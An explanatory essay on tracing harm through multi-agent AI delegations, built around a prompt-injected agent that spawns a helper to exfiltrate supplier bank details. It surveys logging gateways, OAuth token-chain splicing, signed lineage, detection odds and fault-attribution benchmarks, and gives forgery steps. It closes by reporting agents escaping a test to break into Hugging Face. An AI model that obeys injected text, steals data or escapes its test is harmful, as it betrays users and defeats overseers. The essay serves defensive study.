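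The result also omits some of the damage that A's branch caused. Suppose F writes a false price in the project notes and B uses it to correct a bill. B makes the correction under d2, so the query will not return it. Surapani and colleagues keep the delegation graph separate from a second graph of where information came from and where it can flow. The bill is connected to A's branch only in the second graph. The W3C's provenance standard, PROV, can describe both graphs, with one relation for acting on another's behalf and another for content derived from other content. Mishra and Sharad present their format as a possible specialisation of PROV, with added rules for issuing and linking identifiers and handling missing records.

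### Attribution without intent

The theorem and the gateway both concern which delegation an action belongs to. Mishra and Sharad state that their system does not infer intent. If an injected instruction leads an agent to make a call, the gateway attributes the call to the delegation in force, just as it would a call the user wanted. The result above therefore includes both E's ordinary work and F's theft.

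An investigator can still use the records to find changes worth reviewing. Mishra and Sharad propose keeping a list of the kinds of tool, action and data that agents use under each delegation, and raising a flag if the list grows without a new approval. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales, and the agent then reads a table of employees' pay and posts details from it in a large Slack channel. This flag would probably not catch F, because A's helpers normally read notes and open web pages.

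### What the evaluation measured

Mishra and Sharad generated artificial logs for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. The researchers simulated three kinds of work, ran each 3,000 times, and tested how well an investigator could reconstruct delegations by grouping events with the same trace. If an event had no trace identifier, they used its session or task identifier if it had one.

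| Simulated work | Causally separate pieces per delegation (median) | Share of a delegation's events found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads from several tools | 35 | 6% |
| Agents creating other agents | 1 | 100% |
| Retries and changes of plan | 55 | 4% |

For parallel reads and retries, an investigator who relied on traces would have missed nearly everything. Grouping by trace worked well for agents that create other agents, the case that matters most here, because each delegation in that simulation happened to produce one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the set-up, and they are right that real systems need not behave this way. The experiment therefore did not test how badly traces break up when agents delegate to each other.

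The researchers also tried grouping events by time, in windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and by a hybrid method that combined traces, sessions, timing, users, agents and tools. Both methods found all the events of the median delegation in every simulation. However, the paper doesn't report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, so this result doesn't show how well either method separates one delegation from another. A method that put all of C's work in one group would find every event under A's delegation, but the group would also contain all of B's.

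The remaining comparisons are hard to use because the paper's text and results table don't match. In the simulation where agents create agents, the text gives the trace method a median of 10,856 possible groupings, but the table lists that number under time windows and lists 1 for the trace method. The text and table also differ on whether the hybrid or time windows had a low recall of 0.79.

The gateway's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers took the correct answers from the gateway's own records. They acknowledge that perfect reconstruction follows from the design for the events it covers. Coverage in the artificial logs was set at 80%, so a list could be perfect for covered events and still lack about a fifth of what the agents did.

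A smaller test with real tool calls, about 70,000 events, measured the gateway's overhead. The average record grew about 72%, from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at production volumes. Queries were much simpler to write, though they ran no faster. By the researchers' count, a question that took 5 to 14 steps of matching and conversion with ordinary logs took 1 to 3 with the gateway's logs.

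### Actions that bypass the gateway

If an agent acts without going through the gateway, there is no record to attribute. For example, a child with command-line access might open a web address from its own script. The gateway also records C asking D for a letter, but not what D then does. Delegation d7 is part of A's branch, yet the query returns no events for it.

How many actions bypass the gateway depends on where it runs. Operators can build it into the agent's own software, where it is easy to install but isn't guaranteed to catch every action. A separate proxy is harder to bypass if the network blocks every other route out. Mishra and Sharad leave that blocking to the operator.

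They suggest that gaps in the logs can be evidence. If an operator keeps an inventory of tools and one of them produces no events during a delegation, someone can investigate. This seems a weak signal on its own, since agents choose their tools as they go and may not have needed that one. The signal is much stronger where the network forces all traffic through the gateway, because any outgoing connection that bypasses it breaks a rule and can set off an alarm.

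Splitting the work among many agents is a less effective way to hide. A could create ten helpers to read one document each and an eleventh to send the contents out. No single helper's record would look alarming, but the query for A's branch would return all eleven records.

All of this assumes the attacker has not taken over the gateway. Mishra and Sharad exclude that case and leave it to other systems to protect stored records from tampering.

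## What signed lineage proves

Lineage records are only as trustworthy as the system that stores them. If an attacker could edit F's log entry to name B as its parent, the operator might suspend the wrong branch. Another company keeps D's records, which raises a further problem.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A hash is a short value computed from data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

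If a trusted service signs F's entry, any later change to the parent field makes the signature invalid. If the entry also contains the hash of A's entry, nobody can alter A's entry unnoticed either. How much this proves depends on who signs each link.

### Earlier agents in an OAuth token

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's data without their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program exchange one token for another when it needs to call a further service. The extension distinguishes delegation, where the new token identifies both the user and the agent, from impersonation, where it identifies only the user and the receiving service can't tell that an agent is involved.

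To request a delegated token, a program sends a subject token, which identifies the party it is working for, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The token service checks both and issues a new one. When C queries the database for A, its token might contain these fields:

```
sub: purchasing manager
act: C
     act: A
          act: R
```

The outermost actor, C, is the current one, and the most deeply nested actor, R, is the earliest, so the token carries its own lineage. However, the standard requires a service deciding whether to grant access to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and it treats earlier actors as "informational only".

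A database that follows this rule could not refuse C's query on the grounds that A appears in the history, even after the operator learns that an attacker controls A. It could refuse C as the current actor, but that would also stop C's work for B. Cancelling A's token would not necessarily cancel C's, because the standard does not require implementations to pass revocations on.

### Chain splicing

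The token service typically signs the finished token, but the OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, does not require a signature on each step in the delegation chain. In *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, written for the OAuth working group, Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) argues that an attacker can therefore combine parts of two genuine delegations into a chain that never happened.

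One of the write-up's examples is a hospital. Dr Patel, in oncology, delegates to a clinical notes agent, which delegates to a lab results agent. Dr Kim, in radiology, delegates to an imaging agent, which delegates to a report generator. An attacker who controls the clinical notes agent could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker takes Dr Patel's token, which the clinical notes agent holds legitimately.
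2. They obtain a credential for the report generator, for example from a shared log.
3. They send both to the token service, with Dr Patel as the subject and the report generator as the actor.
4. The token service finds both signatures valid and issues a new signed token, in which Dr Patel has delegated to the clinical notes agent and the clinical notes agent to the report generator.

The report generator's credential might now give it unauthorised access to cancer patients' records. The token service followed the standard, which does not require it to check that the two tokens come from the same delegation.

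The write-up also covers a report generator that joins the attack and willingly hands over its credential. The chain is more accurate in that case, because the clinical notes agent did bring in the report generator, though without permission. If the credential were stolen, the chain would implicate an agent that had done nothing.

Chhaya reasons from the text of the standard and does not demonstrate the attack on a real product. Chhaya argues that the integrity of logged information matters because people use it in audits, even though the standard tells services not to base access decisions on earlier actors. This argument is convincing for lineage, since an investigator would use this history to decide which agents to suspend.

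Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, argued in the working group that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each token service, and doubted that one rule could suit them all. Lombardo also questioned the write-up's real-world precedent, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID. That flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer they belonged to. Chhaya (2026) conceded that the parallel was weaker than first presented, and mainly asked for the specification to name the attacks. To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream token service checks the integrity of delegation chains.

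One remedy under discussion is for each token to name its intended agent. Dr Patel's token would name the clinical notes agent, so the token service would reject it if it were presented with the report generator's credential. But the attacker could first ask the token service for a token that names the report generator. If the service issued one without checking whether the clinical notes agent may delegate to the report generator, the service itself would create the spliced lineage.

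Closing that gap requires a policy on who may delegate to whom. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related draft, pointed out that a complete list of permitted delegations is impractical because an agent may discover only midway through a task which helpers it needs. The token service could instead check each delegation as it happens, but this would slow every step, and an outage would stop all delegation. Such a check could prevent the hospital attack, but it would not stop A from creating F, because A has permission to create helpers.

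*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard with six variants. In the three "verified" ones, each agent that passes work on signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a running hash that binds the steps together. In all six, the token service must confirm that an agent presenting a token was one of its intended recipients. The draft warns that a valid chain does not make the content of a request safe.

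The draft also has no standard way to find the other children of a parent, because each token carries a single path. An investigator with F's token could trace F back to the user, but would need the token service's stored records to find E.

### A chain that starts with a person's approval

An OAuth token can identify the user without recording what the user agreed to. In *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance), Dalugoda (2026) proposes a token that starts from the user's approval.

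When the purchasing manager approves the price check, an issuing service creates a token that contains the manager's identity and the purpose in plain words. The token also sets the class of data involved, whether agents may use the network, and when it expires, which is 24 hours later by default. It can also list the permitted tools and limit the number of delegations. The service signs all of these fields.

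Each agent then adds a record, called a hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on each hop covers the original signature and all the earlier hops:

```
signature_n = Sign(root signature, hop_1, ..., hop_(n-1), new hop_n)
```

F's chain would have hops for R, A and F. If someone changed A's hop to name B, the signatures on A's hop and F's hop would both fail.

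A recipient can check the chain offline, using only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time. The software checks the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the hop numbering, each hop's signature, the hop count and the session. According to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

In the first version of HDP, the issuer makes every signature with its own key. A valid hop therefore proves that the issuer recorded it, but not that the named agent produced it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version. The analysis excludes theft of the issuer's key.

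The seven checks also seem to miss the removal of the last hop. Dalugoda states that removing any hop breaks the chain, but this is true only if other hops follow it. If F deleted its own hop at the end of the chain, the valid chain that A had passed on would remain and pass every check. A recipient would notice only by comparing the last name in the chain with the agent making the request.

A misleading summary is harder to deal with. F's hop could read "list prices at three suppliers" regardless of what A had told F to do, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot detect this. HDP helps mainly when an injected instruction leads to an action with a forged token or no token, which would stand out in an audit, but F has a genuine token.

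Few deployed agents sign their requests yet. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that only one of 30 systems, ChatGPT Agent, did.

### Output receipts and ancestry records

Stolen keys are a particular concern when several companies are involved. If attackers stole the signing key of D's company, they could write to suppliers about a new account number and claim that C had ordered the letter. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu, deals with this case.

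An investigator would want to know whether C's deployer authorised the delegation to D and which company released this exact letter. Liu and Yu use separate evidence for each question.

Output receipts show which company released the letter. Software at D's company hashes each output as it leaves and signs a record containing the hash, D's parent, the time of creation, an expiry time and a random number that prevents reuse. D does not hold the signing key or fill in these fields. If someone changes the account number in transit, the hash will no longer match, but if D wrote the wrong number itself, the receipt will still be valid.

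Ancestry records show who authorised the delegation. Liu and Yu compare three designs:

- **Signed list:** each agent's record contains the hash of its parent's record, and the agent's own deployer signs it.
- **Merkle chain:** each record contains one hash that summarises all the records from the root down. The software produces it by combining hashes in pairs until one remains, which makes it possible to prove a single ancestor without showing the whole path. The agent's own deployer signs the record here too.
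- **Co-signed graph:** if a delegation crosses from one deployer to another, both deployers sign the same description of the link.

For the delegation from C to D, the co-signed description would look like this:

```
link = (protocol label, hash(C's record), D's record)
signatures = Sign_employer(link), Sign_D's-company(link)
```

The link covers every field of D's record except the signatures the deployers are still creating. A delegation within one company needs only that company's signature.

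All three designs bind each agent to its parent. If they only signed each agent's identity separately, an attacker could delete A's record and present F as R's child, and every remaining record would still pass its own check.

### What a stolen child key allows

To make the false letter look like C's work, the attackers need a record that names C as D's parent. Under the signed list, they can produce one in four steps:

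1. They copy C's record, which is visible to others in the chain.
2. They compute its hash.
3. They write a new record for D with that hash in the parent field.
4. They sign it with the stolen key.

Every check then passes. Under the Merkle chain, they must also recalculate the summary hash, which they can do from the same records. Neither design requires anything from C's deployer.

Under the co-signed graph, the record also needs the employer's signature on this link, and the attackers don't have the employer's key. They can't reuse the signature from an earlier letter either, because it covers that letter's hash and random number. This protection depends on the employer's signing service refusing links that its own agents did not request.

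Liu and Yu prove the difference formally. Their attacker holds one child's key, can collect signatures on legitimate links, and wins by producing an accepted link to a parent that never signed it. The attacker has a negligible probability of winning against the co-signed graph, because an accepted link must contain the parent's signature, which the attacker would have to forge. The probability is one against the signed list and the Merkle chain.

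The result is different if the attacker has other keys:

| Stolen key | Attack | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Claim a false parent at another company | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's | Change the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's | Rewrite a run of that company's own records | Accepted | Accepted |
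| Both companies' | Invent a delegation between them | Accepted | Accepted |

Co-signing does not protect delegations within a company. The purchasing manager's employer runs R, A, B, C, E and F, so someone with the employer's key could rewrite F's record to make F a child of B. The additional signature protects only the delegations to D.

The additional signature also makes delegation less reliable. The parent's deployer has to be online, and if it refuses or takes too long to respond, the delegation fails.

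### Tests, delays and trust

Liu and Yu tested all three designs against attempts to insert an orphan record, remove a record from the middle, move a record to another chain, and change an ancestor after it had children. They ran 1,000 trials of each attack on each design, first on the ancestry checks alone and then on the complete receipts. Including a test of extra children, described below, they ran 27,000 trials, and the software accepted no invalid record. They rightly call this a test of whether the software carries out its checks, and it does not measure the security of the underlying cryptography.

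With ancestry five levels deep, the ancestry check took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the signed list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These differences are small beside the time a model takes to respond, as a live test showed. In that test, a parent service found a child agent and sent it a task, and the child called a tool and wrote an answer using a small local model. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions:

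| Condition | Average total time | Size of evidence | Claim signed only with the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes | Could not be checked |
| Signed list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed graph was 5.5% slower than no evidence but slightly faster than the signed list, even though it involves more work. With only 30 tasks per condition, these differences are probably due in large part to chance. The direct measurements are more informative. In the co-signed condition, issuing the child's evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and the complete check took 16.7, while the model's answer took 681.3.

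The researchers also ran the co-signed design on three Amazon cloud machines in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Issuing a record took 3.65 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.02. The test ran without connection encryption, a key-management service or a model. The system rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key, and it issued no record when the parent refused to sign.

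The scheme makes no assumption that the models are honest, but it does rely on several other things:

- Each deployer's software must sign what it actually released. For D, the employer has to take this on trust.
- Only legitimate deployers may enter the registry of public keys. If attackers could enrol themselves, their records would look like anyone else's.
- Signing keys must stay secret, apart from the single stolen key in the analysis.
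- The verifier must apply every check. It can remember which random numbers it has seen, but it cannot tell whether someone has already used a record with another verifier.

### Extra children under a valid parent

In sibling fan-out, the remaining attack that Liu and Yu consider, an attacker creates extra children under a real parent without forging anything. Each child's record has the right parent, the right depth and all the required signatures, so a verifier that checks one child's path back to the root will find nothing wrong.

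Catching extra children requires a limit on how many a parent may have. In Liu and Yu's proposal, a signed policy sets that limit and the verifier counts the children it has seen. In the tests, a counter of this kind rejected all 3,000 attempts to exceed the limit. The researchers attribute this to the counter rather than the signatures, and they excluded fan-out from the tests on complete receipts.

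A counter can fail if A's helpers present their records to different services. Each service might count only one child, and none would reach the limit unless the services shared a count. HDP's limit on hops would not help, because it restricts the length of a chain, and fifty helpers under A would all be at the third hop. Codex's cap on open agent threads does limit breadth, which would make it harder to split a theft among many helpers at once.

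However, a limit cannot distinguish a harmful child from a harmless one:

| Limit on A's children | E, created at 10:02 | F, created at 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| One | Allowed | Refused, even if its task is honest |
| Two | Allowed | Allowed, even if its task is theft |

A limit of one would stop the theft only because E happened to come first. If A had read the poisoned page at 10:01, E could have been the malicious child and still been within the limit.

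F does not need to exceed a limit. Its record correctly names A as its parent, and the employer's signature is sufficient because the employer runs both agents. If another company ran F, the link would need a co-signature from the employer as A's deployer. The employer's signing service would provide a genuine one because A asked for F. Co-signing exposes a child whose claimed parent never agreed to the delegation, so it would not expose F.

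The co-signature might also come too late to prevent harm. The link includes the hash of the child's output, so in the live test the parent's side signed only after the child had called its tool and written its answer. If the employer refused to sign at that point, F would lack a valid record, but it could already have sent the bank details.

Signatures can rule out forged ancestry as long as the necessary keys are safe, but an agent can use its true ancestry to do harm. Signatures still help an investigator who already knows that A was compromised at 10:05, because they make it much harder for an attacker to hide F in another branch.

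*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that signatures are not enough. It studies independently run agents that each do part of a task and delegate the rest. A malicious agent can do damage while following the protocol, for instance by always delegating to the least capable agent available. The paper therefore combines a signed trace of every action with an auditor that uses a language model to interpret the trace.

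In tests with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the auditor detected 98% of attacks and attributed them to the right agent. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents do not cooperate, so the figure may not apply if an attacker controls both A and F.

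## Telling a malicious child from a harmless one

F's log entry is accurate, its signatures are genuine and its scope lies within A's. None of this helps an investigator who wants to know whether F is stealing bank details, for a reason that takes four steps to set out:

1. A spawn record, the log entry for a child's creation, stores the parent, the child, the scope and the approval, usually with a time and an outcome.
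2. A compromised parent can create a malicious child whose record has the same contents as a harmless child's would have had.
3. Any method that uses only the record must treat identical records alike.
4. Therefore no such method can separate every malicious child from every harmless one.

The third step is true by definition, but the first two depend on the system. The first describes the logs most operators keep today, though those logs could record more. The second holds if the harmful job needs only permissions that the parent's ordinary children also have, as F's job does. If A had needed to give F permission to write to suppliers, the scope field would have looked odd.

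So a malicious child can look like a harmless one, but the argument doesn't establish how often this happens. An unusual record may still be a reason for suspicion, and a probability can express how strong that reason is.

### The argument as odds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a child is malicious once an investigator has seen its record:

```
odds after = odds before × P(record if malicious) / P(record if harmless)
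```

The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious helpers with a given record divided by the share of harmless helpers with the same record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of A's harmless helpers have a record like F's, and so do 80% of the malicious ones. The ratio is then 1, and the record doesn't help the investigator tell whether F is malicious. If attackers took more care than honest agents to look ordinary, the ratio would rise above 1, and F's unremarkable record would count slightly against F.

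Now suppose A creates a helper that may write to suppliers. If one in 1,000 harmless helpers has this permission and one in 20 malicious helpers does, the permission is 50 times as common among malicious helpers. This is evidence of malice, but it might not be enough. If the odds of malice were 1 to 999 before considering the permission, the helper would still be about twenty times more likely to be harmless than malicious.

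Lineage becomes more useful once the operator learns from another source that an attacker has controlled A since 10:05. That news might raise the odds that F is malicious from 1:999 to about even, while barely changing the odds for B. The news causes the increase, and the lineage shows which agents it applies to.

### Process lineage on ordinary computers

Security teams already use ancestry to find malware. A running program, or process, can start other processes, so the processes on a computer form a family tree, much as a group of agents does. *Process Lineage Analysis*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, describes how analysts examine a process's ancestors and siblings, how long each ran and in what order they started. For example, a process is suspicious if it neither started at boot nor came from another process. MITRE also describes a rule that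 stops Microsoft Word from starting any program outside an approved location.

The rule for Word works because a word processor rarely needs to start other programs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that command shells make up one in 100,000 of the programs Word starts in harmless use and one in five of those it starts during attacks. The likelihood ratio is then 20,000. Even if only one launch in a million belonged to an attack, seeing a shell would raise the odds of an attack to about 1 to 50, high enough that the launch is well worth checking.

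An agent's children can vary widely. As *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* notes, an agent may use different tools each time it gets the same request, backtrack after a failure, or divide the work in ways its user did not expect. A research agent that creates three helpers today and nine tomorrow, some with access to files, may be doing its job well. This variety makes odd records more common among harmless children. If one in 50 of A's harmless helpers had permission to write to suppliers, instead of one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio would drop from 50 to 2.5.

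A deployer can make lineage informative again by allowing only a few fixed types of child agent. Any other type would then stand out, or the software could refuse to create it. This restriction reduces flexibility, which is much of the reason for letting agents create children at all. It also wouldn't expose F, since F is a standard helper.

MITRE warns that an attacker can falsify a process's recorded parent and so defeat later analysis. Signed lineage makes an agent's recorded parent much harder to falsify, but F doesn't need to falsify it, because its true parent already makes it look legitimate.

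### How strong the evidence must be

Malicious children are presumably rare, and this makes them hard to find even with a good detector. The following numbers are invented. An operator's agents create 10,000 children, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious children and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
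|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are correct, a precision of about 9%. The odds formula gives the same answer. The odds that a child is malicious are 1 to 999 before an alarm, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%) gives odds of 95 to 999 after one.

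Even if the detector caught every malicious child, precision would be only about 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Alternatively, a second check with the original detector's error rates, applied to the children it flagged, would raise precision to 90%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. Two language models that read the same task description would probably make many of the same mistakes.

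A precision of 9% is still useful because a reviewer could read about 109 flagged cases instead of 10,000 and expect to find nine or ten of the malicious children. Such an alarm might justify a short restriction on the child, but hardly a permanent revocation.

An alarm from the same detector is far more reliable when the operator already has grounds for suspicion. If the odds that F is malicious are even because an attacker controlled A when it created F, an alarm raises them to 95 to 1. This is a good reason to combine detection with lineage, which operators can use to identify the small group of agents for which an alarm is credible.

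### What else an operator could log

Four kinds of evidence could separate F's two possible versions. They need different logs, and all of them cost some privacy.

| Evidence | What to log | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The child's task and context | The full task text and everything the child received at creation | High, since the context may include the user's conversation and confidential documents |
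| Untrusted data that influenced the parent | The source of each item the parent read, and how far the operator trusts it | Lower if the log holds only identifiers, though a list of pages reveals what people are working on |
| Actions compared with the task | Every tool call, with its inputs and destination, alongside the task | High, since the inputs may contain the bank details themselves |
| Patterns across siblings | The same records for all of a parent's children, kept long enough to compare | Grows over time into a profile of a person's or team's work |

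If A had openly told F to send bank details to an unknown website, the task text would show it. The task text would not show an instruction that F inherited in copied context, so the operator needs both the task text and the copied context. Task text can also cause false alarms. Someone correcting bills has good reason to ask for suppliers' bank details, so a detector that matches the phrase "bank details" would often flag B's branch.

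Tracking untrusted data means attaching a label to whatever an agent reads and passing the label on to whatever it writes. A simple rule is:

```
trust(output) = the lowest trust among the inputs
```

When A reads the poisoned page at 10:05, A's context receives the label "outside web page". The label passes to the task A writes for F at 10:07, to any project notes A changes, and to any bill B corrects using those notes. A search of A's branch would miss the bills.

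A's job is to read web pages, so every task it writes after the first page will carry the label, whether or not the page was poisoned. If all its malicious children and 95% of its harmless ones carry the label, the likelihood ratio for malice is only about 1.05. A missing label is much better evidence because, if tracking is complete, a child without the label cannot have received its instructions from a web page through A.

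Recording the exact page would help more, because an operator who later learned that the page was poisoned could look up everything exposed to it. But the record would not show whether the page had changed A's decision. An article in Business News This Week, promoting a security product from Check Point, recommends recording six things about each piece of context: its origin, trustworthiness, purpose, freshness, sensitivity and influence on the agent's decisions. Influence matters most to an investigator and is probably the hardest to record, because a model combines everything in its context.

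Comparing a child agent's actions with its assigned task catches an agent that should be listing prices but starts reading payroll files. It will also flag honest agents that improvise, and miss thefts that look like the assigned work, as F's does.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a related approach on customer-service agents that failed without producing an error. Their monitor learned what successful runs looked like and then scored each new run by its distance from them. They report the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where guessing would give 50%:

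| What the monitor used | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | 78.7% |
| The number of steps | 71.6% |
| The text of the run | 55.1% |
| A language model's judgement of the run | 43.3% |

The language model was a poor judge, labelling 99% of the runs as failures. In a separate analysis of runs with no tool errors, the best method's score fell to 62.4%. Those agents were incompetent rather than malicious, but the lower figure is probably more relevant to F, whose theft would also produce no error. Only the party running the model can read its internal activity, so the purchasing manager's employer could not use this method on D.

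The monitor's main setting allows false alarms on 10% of successful runs, which would mean 999 false alarms in the invented example. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first, which seems right.

Sibling comparisons could reveal that A has created forty helpers in a minute, or that one helper sends far more data than the others. They are unreliable when siblings have different jobs. Each of A's helpers visits different suppliers' websites, so F's visit to a new address would look normal. Comparisons across different kinds of work can mislead. In the customer-service tests, failed runs were usually longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks. If A had been compromised before it created any helpers, they might all share the same planted instruction, leaving no healthy sibling for comparison.

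### Experiments on finding the responsible agent

Most published tests of this kind concern accidental errors. In fault attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where the error occurred. The results give some idea of how much an investigator can learn from a log after a visible failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for this problem, built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error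 occurred.

Missing information explains part of this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause, because the logs held only what the agents wrote and not what they had read. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with the agents' inputs included:

| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
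|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete logs, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The practical lesson from the first two rows is to log what each child receives as well as what it returns. Rerunning the system to test a suspected cause added less.

However, the agent found responsible in these tests may not be the one an operator should suspend. If one agent makes a mistake and the agent assigned to check its work lets the mistake through, Chen and colleagues hold the checker responsible. For example, if R is supposed to check the prices A reports and misses a false one, R is at fault by this definition, even though the attacker controls A. An operator who suspended only R would leave the compromised agent running.

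Some high scores also mean less than they appear to. Naagarajan and Streif found that the rule of always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in their data. The rule scored well because of how people had labelled the failures. An agent that gives up has no obvious moment of failure, so they put the label near the end. Only 66 of the 596 failures had a decisive step that a rerun could confirm, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still beat the rule on other data.

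Newer benchmarks avoid the labelling problem by using runs with known, deliberately injected faults. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by injecting an error into a successful run and kept only if the error changed the outcome. An injected error is closer to an attack than an ordinary mistake is. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models now identify the cause in the single-agent runs almost perfectly, so it tests only on the 1,750 multi-agent runs that are purely text.

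The most informative experiment for spawn records is *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, August 2026). Zhu and Pu generated 312 runs of a simple job in which agents and other components update a record and check the result. In 216 runs, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Later components handled the reference correctly, so they updated the wrong record, and the final check found the mismatch. Zhu and Pu then removed different parts of the logs and asked five recent models what had happened.

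With complete logs, the models correctly identified the step where the error began in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. With logs reduced to facts such as event types, tool calls, success or failure, and the links between steps, they still detected nearly every failed run but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly all their answers gave the later step where the damage became visible.

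Even the success at recognising failures might not carry over to F, because these runs ended with a check that reported an error, while F's theft ends with a log entry that reads "success".

Zhu and Pu's results also show that removing content from logs to protect privacy can make origins harder to find. When they blanked out the content and kept the structure, the models again found at most 0.5% of the origins. But operators may not need to keep all the content. In a further test, accuracy stayed between 81.2% and 100% without the tools' inputs and results, as long as the logs still showed what each component had decided and where its information came from. Removing only the information about sources reduced accuracy to between 9% and 66%. This supports keeping a record of sources, although the test had no attacker and did not follow planted text from one agent to another. The test also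 doesn't establish which data operators can safely drop, since the clearest evidence against F would be the web address it opened, which is a tool input.

These figures are probably optimistic for real systems. On 218 of the natural failures from TraceElephant, the same five models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they had full logs, and in no cases when the content was blanked out.

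Zhu and Pu also tested cases like E's and F's entries. They gave the models pairs of logs that were identical in every visible detail but had different origins, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. They then repeated the test but told the models to rule out other possible origins before answering.

| Model | Found the origin with complete logs | Named one origin without sufficient evidence | The same, with the added instruction |
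|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who asks a model which child is to blame may therefore get a confident answer that the log does not support. The instruction helped three of the models, but it also made them somewhat more likely to decline to answer when the evidence was sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 34% of those cases, up from 24.3%.

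Laws and colleagues' auditor achieved 98% against deliberately malicious agents, which looks much better, but those agents did not cover for each other, whereas A and F might.

### Would logging every prompt settle the question?

One objection to the argument about spawn records is that it holds only because the records contain so little. On this view, if the operator kept every prompt, every message and the model's written reasoning, someone could read them to learn what F was trying to do.

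This is partly right. Zhu and Pu's results show that a log is much more useful when it includes decisions and sources, and a message from A saying "send the bank details to this address" would be damning. But a complete log could still leave the investigator unsure in two cases.

One problem is that A may give F a false reason for a task. It could tell F to confirm the suppliers' bank details with a "payment verification service" before the bills go out. Companies do check account numbers with outside services, so the task is plausible, and F's actions match it exactly. Whether it is theft depends on who runs the service, and the prompt doesn't show that. The investigator would have to look up the service's address or ask the purchasing manager whether anyone had requested the check.

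F may also be entirely sincere. It receives the instruction from its legitimate parent, believes it is verifying accounts and does the job carefully. If asked about its purpose, it would give an honest but wrong answer. Searching its reasoning for lies or hidden motives would turn up nothing, because the harmful purpose belongs to whoever wrote the web page.

A complete log would at least let the investigator trace the instruction back to that page. The best test of F's task is then whether it came from the user or from something A read, regardless of F's intent. The source can still be hard to determine if A paraphrased the page, combined it with a real request, or misunderstood it with no attacker involved.

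### Inferring a goal from thousands of actions

A long series of actions can reveal a goal that no single action would. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them, so they were not compromised in the sense used here, but investigators also had to work out what the agents were trying to do.

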